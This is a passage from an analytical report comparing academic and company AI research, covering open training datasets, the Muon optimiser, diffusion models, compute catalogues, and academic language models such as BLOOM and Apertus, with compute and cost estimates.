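Google's CoCa, trained on private data that included JFT, had already reached 86.1% on ImageNet by the time the H/14 model reached 78.0%. Cherti and colleagues found that ImageNet error fell in proportion to compute^−0.11 with the LAION data. At that rate, cutting the error from 22.0% to 13.9% would have taken about 66 times the compute of the H/14 run. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the range they tested, and CoCa also had a different design. JFT was also unusually helpful for this test, because 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories have a counterpart among JFT's labels. Even so, private data probably saved Google a great deal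 of compute.

OpenAI's data was better than LAION's for some tasks and worse for others. On ImageNet, doubling compute removed about 10% of errors with OpenAI's data and 7% with LAION's. When the task was to find the right image for a caption, doubling compute removed about 3% with OpenAI's data and 5% with LAION's. Cherti and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how each group selected its image-text pairs, though they had only a few OpenAI models to compare.

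Companies could also use the open data that helped academics match an older company model. Google trained a new image generator, Imagen, partly on LAION-400M, and Schuhmann and colleagues report that Imagen outperformed OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material, more than 1,008 of them according to Data Phoenix's *LAION introduced Re-LAION 5B, a relaunch of the popular dataset*. LAION took the dataset offline, and researchers lost access to the largest public collection of its kind for about eight months. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version in August 2024, after checking the dataset against lists from child protection organisations. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION removed 2,236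 links, or about one in 2.6 million.

David Thiel, who led the Stanford investigation, argued that a scrape of the entire internet, if made at all, should have stayed within a research operation. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes him saying that open release needed much more rigorous attention. Schuhmann and colleagues had warned against using the dataset in products, but they could not enforce the warning once the dataset was public. Volunteers who spend $10,000 on a dataset also cannot afford much checking.

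Yet Stanford could find the links only because the dataset was open. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same check on the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. Publishing a dataset therefore carries legal and reputational risks that a company can avoid by keeping its data secret, whether or not the secret data is cleaner.

### Text models in 2025 and 2026

Public text data has grown even faster than public image data. In 2024, the company Hugging Face released FineWeb, about 15 trillion tokens of English text from Common Crawl, 50 times as much as GPT-3 trained on. Stanford HAI reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so an open project can now come fairly close in quantity. Hugging Face also released a smaller educational selection from FineWeb, chosen by a classifier trained on ratings generated by Meta's Llama 3. As with LAION, a company's released model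 helped to filter the public data.

OLMo, a family of language models from the non-profit research institute Ai2, is the best-known test of what careful data selection can achieve. Ai2 publishes the training data along with the models. For OLMo 3, its researchers removed duplicates on a large scale, selected text by quality, and used different data mixtures at different stages of training. They repeatedly tested and revised candidate mixtures, which itself takes compute.

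Stanford HAI compares OLMo 3.1 Think 32B with xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. It calls their results comparable on several benchmarks, including AIME 2025, a mathematics exam for high school students. But its own chart gives 78.1% for OLMo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4, so OLMo made three times as many mistakes. On an exam with 30 questions, those scores are about 23 and 28 right answers. The exam may also understate the gap, because Grok 4 was close to the maximum score.

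OLMo's result is still remarkable for such a small model, but Stanford HAI goes too far in crediting it to "pruning, deduplication, and curation alone". The Think models also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Nobody trained OLMo and Grok on each other's data, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of data from the effects of compute and method, which the LAION experiments did.

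The data that companies still keep private is mostly for the stages after pre-training. A company with a popular chatbot can see what people ask for and which answers they reject. Companies also pay programmers, doctors and other experts to write and grade answers. For reinforcement learning, they build or buy large collections of tasks that can be checked automatically, such as a faulty program with tests that the repaired version must pass. Volunteers cannot collect this material from Common Crawl, because it was never on the web.

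The data explanation therefore fits today's language models better than it fits CLIP. It is hard to tell how much better, because the companies publish neither the data nor experiments that leave it out. The open models may also look stronger in mathematics than they would elsewhere, since exam problems with known answers are easy to find and check. The gap could be wider in work where success depends on expert judgement or on what users want.

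Open developers can use synthetic data, which is written by another model, as a partial substitute. Stanford HAI finds good evidence that synthetic data helps after pre-training, but no definitive evidence that it can replace human text during pre-training. Companies have begun to pay for text that they might once have taken from the web. In May 2025, Amazon agreed to license articles from the *New York Times* for training, and Meta was reportedly in similar talks with news organisations. Stanford HAI cites a projection by Epoch AI that developers could exhaust public human text between 2026 and 2032. After that, the size of a developer's dataset may depend increasingly on its budget, as the size of its training runs already does.

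## Methods invented with little compute and adopted by large developers

Training a frontier model costs millions of dollars, but many of the methods involved began as experiments that cost a few thousand dollars or less. If universities can still invent such methods, they can help improve the leading models even though they can't build them.

A method passes through three stages before it reaches a frontier model. Its inventors first get it to work in small experiments. Somebody then tests it in training runs large enough to reveal problems that don't appear in small ones. Finally, a developer uses it in a model released to the public. For the Muon optimiser and diffusion models, the published details are enough to estimate the compute used at each stage.

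### How Muon updates a network

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step, the gradient measures how changing each weight would change the error, and a rule called the optimiser turns the gradient into an update. Most developers of large language models have used AdamW, an optimiser that sets the size of each weight's update separately. Muon, another optimiser, computes the update for a whole matrix of weights together.

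Muon starts from the momentum M, a running average of recent gradients. Any matrix is the product of three others, M = U S Vᵀ, where U and V hold a set of directions and S holds the strength of each. In language models, a few directions usually have almost all the strength, so the network learns little in the others. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal. In its ideal form, with a learning rate η that sets the step size, the update is

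W_new = W_old − η U Vᵀ

Calculating U and V exactly takes too long on a GPU. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1, then uses matrix multiplication to apply the same polynomial to every strength five times:

φ(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Suppose the momentum has two directions, with strengths of 1 and 0.01. Over the five rounds, the weaker one becomes 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and 0.70. The stronger one moves back and forth between about 0.7 and 1.1 and also ends at 0.70. Keller Jordan, who led Muon's development, found that the exact final value hardly matters. Jordan (2024) reports in *Modded-NanoGPT* that the added training time is less than 2%.

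Muon's inventors found it mostly by experiment, and researchers still disagree about why making its updates equally strong in every direction helps. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual geometric explanation and argue that Muon works because it guarantees a good step size.

### The speed contests

Jordan was an independent researcher when he developed Muon. He later joined OpenAI. His early experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images. Competitors race to train a network on it to 94% accuracy, and Muon cut the record from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 seconds on one A100 GPU. At that speed, a researcher can try more than 1,300 variants in an hour on one GPU.

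In October 2024, Jordan used Muon in the GPT-2 speed contest that METR later analysed. Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 minutes on eight H100s. The record run used 3.3 GPU-hours, which cost $5 to $10 at the prices Denain and Wu assume. In a larger test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Muon matched the biggest version of GPT-2 after 10 hours on eight H100s, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW. Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of the cloud company Hyperbolic, provided most of the GPU time.

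A university group could have paid for all of this, and two MIT researchers, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, contributed an important part. They had suggested the fast approximation in a theoretical paper and sent Jordan a draft. Jordan writes that an exact calculation would have made Muon too slow to be useful.

Academics had also come close to Muon before. In 2015, David Carlson and colleagues equalised the strengths of gradients, but with a slower method and no momentum. In 2022, Mark Tuddenham and two colleagues at the University of Southampton applied momentum after the equalising step, whereas Muon applies it before. Their method performed worse than a well-tuned standard optimiser, and few people noticed it. A lack of compute is unlikely to explain why these attempts fell short, since the experiments that later succeeded needed so little.

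Jordan's explanation is that research on optimisers had poor standards of evidence. Many papers claimed to beat AdamW only because they had compared their method with a poorly tuned version of it. In a popular contest, the previous record is already well tuned, and anybody who can do better with the old method has a reason to prove it. varunneal, a contributor to the contest, quotes Jordan as concluding, "I only trust speedruns." Muon stayed in use through the next 12 records, which seven different researchers set.

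The contest is evidence for the incentives explanation, though it belongs to neither a university nor a company. Contestants earn credit within days for a faster program, without needing a novel theory or a paper. Others can also build on every record immediately, which the protein researchers of 2018 could not do with one another's methods.

### Moonshot's tests at scale

Jordan did not know whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters, or how to divide its calculations among many GPUs. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, set out to answer both questions.

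Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon's advantage shrank when they trained larger models on more text. Some weights kept growing, which risked making the arithmetic less precise. They addressed this with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. To test it, they trained a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens three times, once each with AdamW, the original Muon, and Muon with weight decay. Each run took about 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP. All three would cost $1,700 to $8,100 on rented H800s, so a university group could also have found this problem and its remedy.

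Moonshot's team also found that Muon's updates were too small for some matrix shapes and too large for others. They rescaled the updates to match the typical size of AdamW's, so developers could keep their existing settings. PyTorch, a standard software library for training neural networks, now offers both Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's.

With these changes, Liu and colleagues compared the optimisers on five model sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon needed about 52% as much compute as AdamW to reach the same performance. However, their fitted curves for the two optimisers move closer together as compute increases, so the saving may be smaller in the largest runs.

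Academics have found a much smaller advantage. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Kaiyue Wen and three colleagues retested eleven optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, according to arxiviq. They tuned every optimiser carefully, including AdamW. calwoo reports in *Muon* that they found Muon to be 1.3 to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Moonshot's figure of 52% corresponds to 1.9 times. It is unclear why the results differ, since Moonshot tuned its settings for AdamW and reused them for Muon, which should have favoured AdamW if anything.

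Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.24 billion of its parameters for each token, not counting token embeddings. Training it on 5.7 trillion tokens took about 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP. A comparison model trained with AdamW on 1.2 trillion tokens took another 1.6 × 10^22. Together the two runs would need 74,000 to 174,000 GPU-hours and cost $110,000 to $520,000. A group with eight GPUs would need more than a year, while the Kempner Institute's planned 1,144 GPUs could finish within a week.

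The results were mixed after both models had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon version scored 37.2 on a programming test, against 29.3 for AdamW, but the two were almost equal on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and AdamW did better on a set of reasoning tasks. Muon also brought no benefit when the team used it to fine-tune another company's model.

Other evidence from larger runs supports Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) finds that Muon does at least as well as AdamW in runs of up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon's advantage grew when the model processed more text between updates, which lets developers use more GPUs at once. A group with eight GPUs has little reason to train that way, so it could miss this benefit.

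### Muon in Kimi and other models

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a million times the compute used for Muon's first record in the GPT-2 contest. At the same assumed speeds and prices, the run would take 2.4 to 5.6 million GPU-hours and cost $3.6 million to $17 million.

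Before training K2, Moonshot had tried Muon on a model with 53 billion parameters, according to Briefly's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer*. Training with Muon can become unstable because the scores in the attention layers grow too large. Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys when a score passes a set limit, which was 100 for K2. The K2 run used QK-Clip and finished without sudden jumps in error.

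Other developers could not simply copy this solution. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another large model trained mostly with Muon, states that the clipping rule repeatedly shrank one set of weights until they approached zero. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck, because Moonshot's training software happened to store the weights in a way that suited Muon and most of the matrices in its model were small. So testing at scale takes engineers as well as chips, and one company's test does not establish whether a method will work for other developers.

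Moonshot still uses Muon. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and independent notes on the report list a variant called Per-Head Muon among the model's components.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, the developers mix random noise into a real image:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the original image, ε is the noise, and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over many steps. If a pixel's value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and a_t is 0.25, the noisy pixel is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.87 × (−0.4), or about 0.05. The network takes the noisy image and the step number as input and predicts the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

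Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley introduced diffusion models in 2015, borrowing the idea from physics. The images these models generated were poor by later standards, and most researchers preferred other methods. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, developed a closely related approach in 2019.

Diffusion models had their breakthrough in 2020, when Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley simplified the training and used a better network. Their CIFAR-10 model set a record for image quality among models that don't use category labels. It trained for 10.6 hours on eight cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, which they considered similar to eight V100 GPUs. That is about 85 GPU-hours, or less than $300 at $3 per GPU-hour. Their longest runs, on larger images, took about two weeks on the same hardware. Google donated the chips, so this university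 result still used a company's compute.

A lack of compute probably did not cause the five-year wait. If the TPUs ran at 30% of their maximum speed, training the CIFAR-10 model took about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Eight of the best consumer graphics cards of 2015 could have trained it in about four days. Researchers in 2015 lacked the right design and training method, which took several years of small experiments to find.

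In 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI trained diffusion models at scale on ImageNet and got better images than generative adversarial networks, the best competing method. Each model took between 150 and 1,000 V100-days to train, or 3,600 to 24,000 GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, each would cost about $11,000 to $72,000, which would be hard but not impossible for many university groups to pay.

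Later that year, Robin Rombach and colleagues, mostly at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, greatly reduced the compute the models needed. They compressed each image, ran the diffusion process on the compressed version, and expanded the result. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, compression could reduce 196,608 numbers to 12,288. Their ImageNet model took about 270 V100-days to train, compared with about 960 for OpenAI's, and produced better images by the usual measure. Scarce compute may have helped here, as it did when Jumper turned to machine learning.

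Many of the same researchers then worked with the companies Stability AI and Runway on Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022. Training it on images from LAION-5B took 150,000 A100 GPU-hours, which Stability AI paid for. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, that would cost $225,000 to $450,000. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen had brought diffusion models to wide attention earlier that year, and DeepMind later used one in AlphaFold 3.

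| Stage | Muon | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing | Jordan, with help from MIT: 3.3 GPU-hours for the first GPT-2 contest record | Stanford and Berkeley: 85 GPU-hours for the 2020 CIFAR-10 model |
| Testing at scale | Moonshot: 74,000–174,000 GPU-hours for Moonlight and its comparison model | OpenAI: 3,600–24,000 GPU-hours per model |
| Deploying | Moonshot: 2.4–5.6 million GPU-hours for Kimi K2 | Stability AI: 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion |

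The GPU-hours come from different chips, so the two columns are only roughly comparable. The figures for inventing each method cover a single successful run, not the failed ones before it. Even so, a university would have had enough compute to invent either method many times over. A well-funded group could have tested diffusion models, but testing Muon in a model like Moonlight required one of the largest academic clusters.

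### Barnett's catalogue

Muon and diffusion models might be exceptions, since both are famous partly because they were invented with little compute. Barnett compiled the catalogue of 36 innovations to find out whether limits on compute would slow the development of better algorithms. The catalogue covers Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three earlier models that they built on. It includes methods only if the developers used them, regardless of how popular the papers were.

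For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper. The total for the Transformer paper is about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1.7 times the paper's own estimate for the big model's final run. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the hardware where the papers reported it.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute. Most of these are faster ways to do the same arithmetic or to divide it among chips, so their inventors could test them without training a whole model. Some still required a lot of hardware. Researchers tested one method, which splits a model across chips, on hardware with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

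Half of the innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could do in four to ten days. At the high end, eleven took between 6.5 × 10^22 and 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Each of those would cost between $80,000 and $2.2 million at the same assumed speeds and prices.

Barnett's other headline estimate, that about half would have been possible with eight H100s, is less certain. Only 23 entries have a hardware figure, and 14 of those are within that limit. The 13 entries without a hardware figure include nine of the eleven that used the most compute, so the true share is probably lower.

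The table in the appendix also gives the type of institution behind each innovation. Universities account for seven of the 36. Their share depends strongly on cost:

| Compute in the original paper | Innovations | From universities |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10^21 FLOP, on hardware no faster than about eight H100s | 11 | 5 |
| All others | 25 | 2 |

Universities produced five of the eleven innovations that needed little compute, including AdamW, from Freiburg, and FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention, mainly from Stanford. They produced almost none of the innovations that needed more. These numbers are small, but they fit the compute explanation well. However, compute cannot explain why companies produced the other six low-compute innovations, including the Transformer, even though universities publish far more papers.

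The share of innovations that can be developed cheaply may also shrink. Excluding those that used almost no compute, the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. If that continues, Barnett expects the median to reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which would cost $1.2 million to $5.6 million at the prices used here.

### When an idea looks minor at small scale

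A university can invent a cheap method but fail to recognise its value. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, examined this problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small Transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Transformers replaced, and measured how fast the error of each fell as compute increased. After subtracting 1.9, the part of the error that no model can remove, they fitted these curves, where C is the training compute in FLOP:

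Transformer error = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM error = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The Transformer's error falls faster with scale than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows. Setting the two errors equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given Transformer.

| Transformer's training compute | Time on one H100 | Compute an LSTM would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | about a minute or less | 15 times as much |
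| 10^18 FLOP | 1–2 hours | 90 times as much |
| 10^20 FLOP | 80–190 hours | 540 times as much |
| 10^22 FLOP | 8,000–19,000 hours | 3,200 times as much |

In their smallest comparison, Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from all the changes they tested together, but they estimate a 3,360-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers far more than small ones, and that a lack of compute can keep researchers from discovering improvements as well as from using them.

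The larger figure is very uncertain. The biggest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters and took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates about 65,000-fold in compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction could put the total gain anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP.

A university would not have overlooked the Transformer either. Eight H100s can do 10^20 FLOP in a day, and at that size an LSTM would already need hundreds of times as much compute to match it. Universities are more likely to overlook methods with a smaller effect. Suppose that a new method ties with the Transformer at 10^20 FLOP, but that its error falls as C^−0.100 instead of C^−0.093, where C is training compute. At 10^18 FLOP, the new method would need about 40% more compute for the same result, and a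 student who tested it there would probably give up. At 10^25 FLOP, the old method would need 2.4 times as much compute as the new one. A company that spends $100 million on such a training run could get the same result for less than half the money by switching.

In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models rather than more training data. Their estimates were wrong partly because their experiments were too small. DeepMind corrected the balance in its 2022 Chinchilla study. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3.7-fold gain by 2023 to the better balance, and Barnett estimates that DeepMind's experiments used about 10^23 FLOP. The Transformer brought a far larger gain, and inventing it took less than a thousandth of that compute.

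Muon has the opposite problem, because its advantage seems to shrink as models grow. A small test can therefore understate or overstate a method's advantage. One partial solution is to run a series of small experiments and measure the trend, as Gundlach's team did with eight V100s in three days. A university can easily run such experiments, but somebody with much more compute still has to check whether the trend continues.

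### Ideas missing from the catalogue

A list of methods used in successful models leaves out the ideas that failed, so it understates the compute needed to find the ones that worked. Suppose that testing an idea takes 10^20 FLOP and that one idea in a hundred works. The list would show 10^20 FLOP for that idea, although researchers used 10^22 FLOP to find it. Jordan describes the literature on optimisers as full of abandoned methods that were reported to beat AdamW. Universities may still be good at this kind of search, because many small groups can each try something different, and no group needs the compute for the other 99 attempts.

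Counting only the compute in the original paper also leaves out testing at larger scale. Barnett's method would put Muon somewhere above 10^20 FLOP, mostly from the comparison at 1.5 billion parameters. Moonshot's published tests, which preceded the Kimi K2 run, used several hundred times as much. Barnett acknowledges this gap and calls the figures a lower bound on the compute the researchers used.

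Some methods invented with little compute are missing from the evidence because nobody wrote a paper about them. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the contest's newer improvements have appeared only in its code repository. Developers are also more likely to cite their own work than other people's. Of the 17 innovations Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3, five came from DeepSeek.

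The largest gap in the evidence is the methods that companies keep secret. Barnett could study Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 only because Meta and DeepSeek described them in detail. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may depend on methods that took far more compute to develop, or they may mostly use improved versions of what everyone else uses. If their secret methods did take that much compute, the share of innovations that a university could develop is well below half.

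Inventing a method may require more compute in the future as AI systems take over the experiments. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the GPT-2 contest record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 seconds in eight attempts. Two other AI systems had contributed to earlier records. These gains are small, but if AI systems become good at searching for new methods, the group that can run the most of them will have an advantage even where each experiment costs only a few dollars.

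## Large models trained on public supercomputers

If universities are held back by a lack of chips, a university that gets many of them should soon build landmark models. Academics rarely get enough chips to test this. Those who answered an April 2024 survey for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) could typically use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more in the cloud. But in France and Switzerland, public supercomputing centres have given academics enough computing time to train one very large language model.

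### BLOOM

BLOOM, which came out in July 2022, has 176 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as GPT-3. The project began when the French agency GENCI granted its founders, the company Hugging Face and a group of French researchers in natural language processing, time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people eventually registered, though only hundreds contributed directly to anything the project released.

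Training took about three and a half months on 384 A100 GPUs, or 1.08 million GPU-hours, worth $1.6 million to $3.2 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume. The model trained on 366 billion tokens, so the run used about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a quarter more than GPT-3's training used.

On HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford, BLOOM was about as accurate in English as the original GPT-3, which was two years older, but less accurate than newer company models. The academics had therefore roughly matched OpenAI's 2020 result once they had a similar amount of compute.

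They might have done better with a smaller model and more text. DeepMind published its Chinchilla study, on the best balance between the two, less than three weeks after BLOOM's training began. The study estimated a language model's error as

error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For BLOOM, the parameter term is 0.06 and the token term is 0.24, so the shortage of text cost it far more than any shortage of parameters. By this formula, a model with 37 billion parameters and 750 billion tokens would have matched BLOOM with less than half the compute. DeepMind's own Chinchilla model used about 1.5 times BLOOM's compute and scored 67.6% on the general knowledge test MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3.

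However, the smaller model would have needed twice as much text, and BLOOM's training had already used the whole dataset about once. The project had assembled 1.61 terabytes of text from 498 datasets, in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Only about 30% of the text was English, or roughly 110 billion tokens, and GPT-3 was trained on more than twice as much English. Tests in English therefore understate what the project achieved, since one of its aims was to serve languages neglected in most large models.

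BLOOM's developers also worked very differently from DeepMind's protein team. They formed 30 working groups, and the organisers encouraged people to join more than one. Some groups studied law, ethics or historical texts. This structure helped to involve many people and document the process, but it was probably a poor way to maximise benchmark scores.

### Apertus and DeepSeek-V3

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, about 41 times as many as BLOOM, using up to 4,096 GPUs (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). They also released the training code, the intermediate versions and the scripts for rebuilding the dataset, and describe the larger version as the first fully open model of its scale.

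The author list has about 100 people, including 17 in the core team and more than a dozen from the supercomputing centre. The project therefore had far more technical staff than the protein groups AlQuraishi described.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released nine months earlier, makes a useful comparison. It is a mixture-of-experts model that stores 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives the training compute of each model:

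Apertus 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The Swiss team's estimate is slightly higher, at about 6.7 × 10^24, because it includes some attention-layer operations that the rule leaves out. DeepSeek (2024) reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training on H800 chips. At full speed, those chips could have done 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the estimate for DeepSeek's model implies that they ran at about 35% of their maximum. That is the top of the range Denain and Wu assume. It is plausible because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process up to twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones.

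DeepSeek-V3 became famous for its low cost. DeepSeek reports that its full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This excludes earlier research and trial runs. If the final run's share of research compute was similar to the shares at Z.ai and MiniMax, research compute cost about $25 million to $45 million in total.

The table also includes Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, because it has the same size and training compute as Apertus.

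| | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2025 | July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Parameters used per token | 70 billion | 70 billion | 37 billion |
| Parameters in total | 70 billion | 70 billion | 671 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | about 15 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
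| GPU-hours | about 6 million | 7.0 million | 2.8 million |
| MMLU score after post-training | about 70% | 83.6% | 88.5% |

Developers run MMLU in slightly different ways, so a gap of two or three points would mean little, but these gaps are much larger. Apertus used almost twice as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 but made more than twice as many mistakes.

Apertus did not match Llama on exam questions, but it did on six tests of common sense and basic language understanding, two of them multilingual. The Swiss academics who built it measured an average of 67.5% for Apertus and 67.3% for Llama, a large company's model of the same size released a year earlier.

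### Why more compute gave a lower score

Architecture explains some of the gap with DeepSeek-V3. Each of its expert layers contains 256 small networks, or experts, plus one that handles every token. For each token, the model calculates how well every expert matches it and uses the eight that match best. The model can therefore store a lot of knowledge without using all of it for each token.

The method fails if a few experts get most of the tokens, because the others then learn little. To prevent this, DeepSeek added a small adjustable number to each expert's matching score when choosing experts. After every training step, the software lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for idle ones. If one expert scores 0.60 for a token and another scores 0.58, the second gets the token once its adjustment exceeds the first's by more than 0.02.

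Apertus uses all its parameters for every token, which makes it easier for small organisations to run. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 140 GB and fits on two 80 GB GPUs, while DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 GB even at one byte per parameter. Llama also uses all its parameters for every token but scored about 14 points higher than Apertus on MMLU, so this design choice probably doesn't explain most of the 18-point gap between Apertus and DeepSeek-V3.

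The academics' training methods were not obviously worse either. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that their changes to the network and the optimiser made training 30% to 40% more efficient in tests on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. These gains can shrink in larger models, as those from the Muon optimiser did in some tests, but the changes are unlikely to make training much less efficient.

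Apertus was also trained on many more languages. About 40% of its training data was not in English, and its web text covered 1,811 languages. But even if the non-English data was useless for an English-language exam, training on the other 9 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3's whole training run. The multilingual aim can therefore explain only part of the gap.

The legal limits on data may matter more. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. The Swiss team removed text from every site that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including text collected before the owner objected. Members of the team tested such exclusions on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They found almost no loss of general knowledge, but worse results in biomedicine when they left out major publishers. That could affect scores on MMLU, which includes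 several sets of medical questions.

Companies may also have used books that the Swiss team would not use. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that many open-weight models allegedly contain large amounts of illegal material, and they cite an article in *The Atlantic* about the pirate library LibGen. Textbooks would be unusually helpful for an exam like MMLU. But neither Meta nor DeepSeek has published its training data, so outsiders cannot measure how much such books contributed.

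The team also gave up some of the training signal to stop the model from reproducing its training text. It used a version of the Goldfish objective, which leaves a small share of tokens out of the error calculation. The software always skips the same tokens in a given passage, so the model cannot memorize the whole passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this prevented verbatim copying without harming performance on other tasks, so the objective probably explains little of the gap.

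Post-training explains little of the MMLU gap, because DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.1% before it. It matters more in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, worth about $10,000, but it used reasoning examples from R1, another DeepSeek model, whose development cost is not included in the $5.576 million. A university could easily have paid for the GPU-hours, but it could not have obtained the examples in 2024.

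Experience from earlier runs also helped DeepSeek. It had tested the main parts of the design in DeepSeek-V2, which by the same rule took about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 2.5 times as much as BLOOM. The largest model in the Swiss team's published architecture tests had 7 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter Apertus was the project's first model of that size. A company that builds one model after another can correct its mistakes in the next one, while an academic project may have to wait years for another allocation of computing time.

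Data selection and experience with earlier models are the most likely reasons for Apertus's lower score, although nobody can say how much each contributed. Both depend partly on compute, because developers compare data mixtures by training trial models. So Apertus is evidence that a large final training run is not enough, but it does not rule out a shortage of compute for experiments as a cause.

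The project also produced many papers, as the incentives explanation predicts. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list 20 related publications, on topics from optimisers to the detection of rare languages. The team also chose to respect opt-outs and cover languages with few speakers, knowing that neither would improve the model's English test scores much.

### From Tsinghua University to Zhipu

In the summer of 2022, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing trained GLM-130B, a model for English and Chinese, on 400 billion tokens. The run used 768 A100 GPUs for about two months and took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth less than BLOOM. Yet GLM-130B scored 44.8% on MMLU, slightly above GPT-3, and in its developers' tests it beat BLOOM in English, probably in part because it concentrated on two languages.

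GLM-130B was partly a company project. *GLM-130B* (2022) lists the company Zhipu as a partner of three Tsinghua groups and as a funder, along with China's national science foundation. Researchers from one of those groups had founded Zhipu in 2019. Later GLM models came from the company, now called Z.ai.

Zhipu released GLM-4.5, a mixture-of-experts model, in July 2025. It uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 23 trillion tokens. Its pre-training took about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than that of Apertus, which came out five weeks later. GLM-4.5 scored 84.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 75.9% for DeepSeek-V3. Much of that gap probably came from training GLM-4.5 to reason at length before answering.

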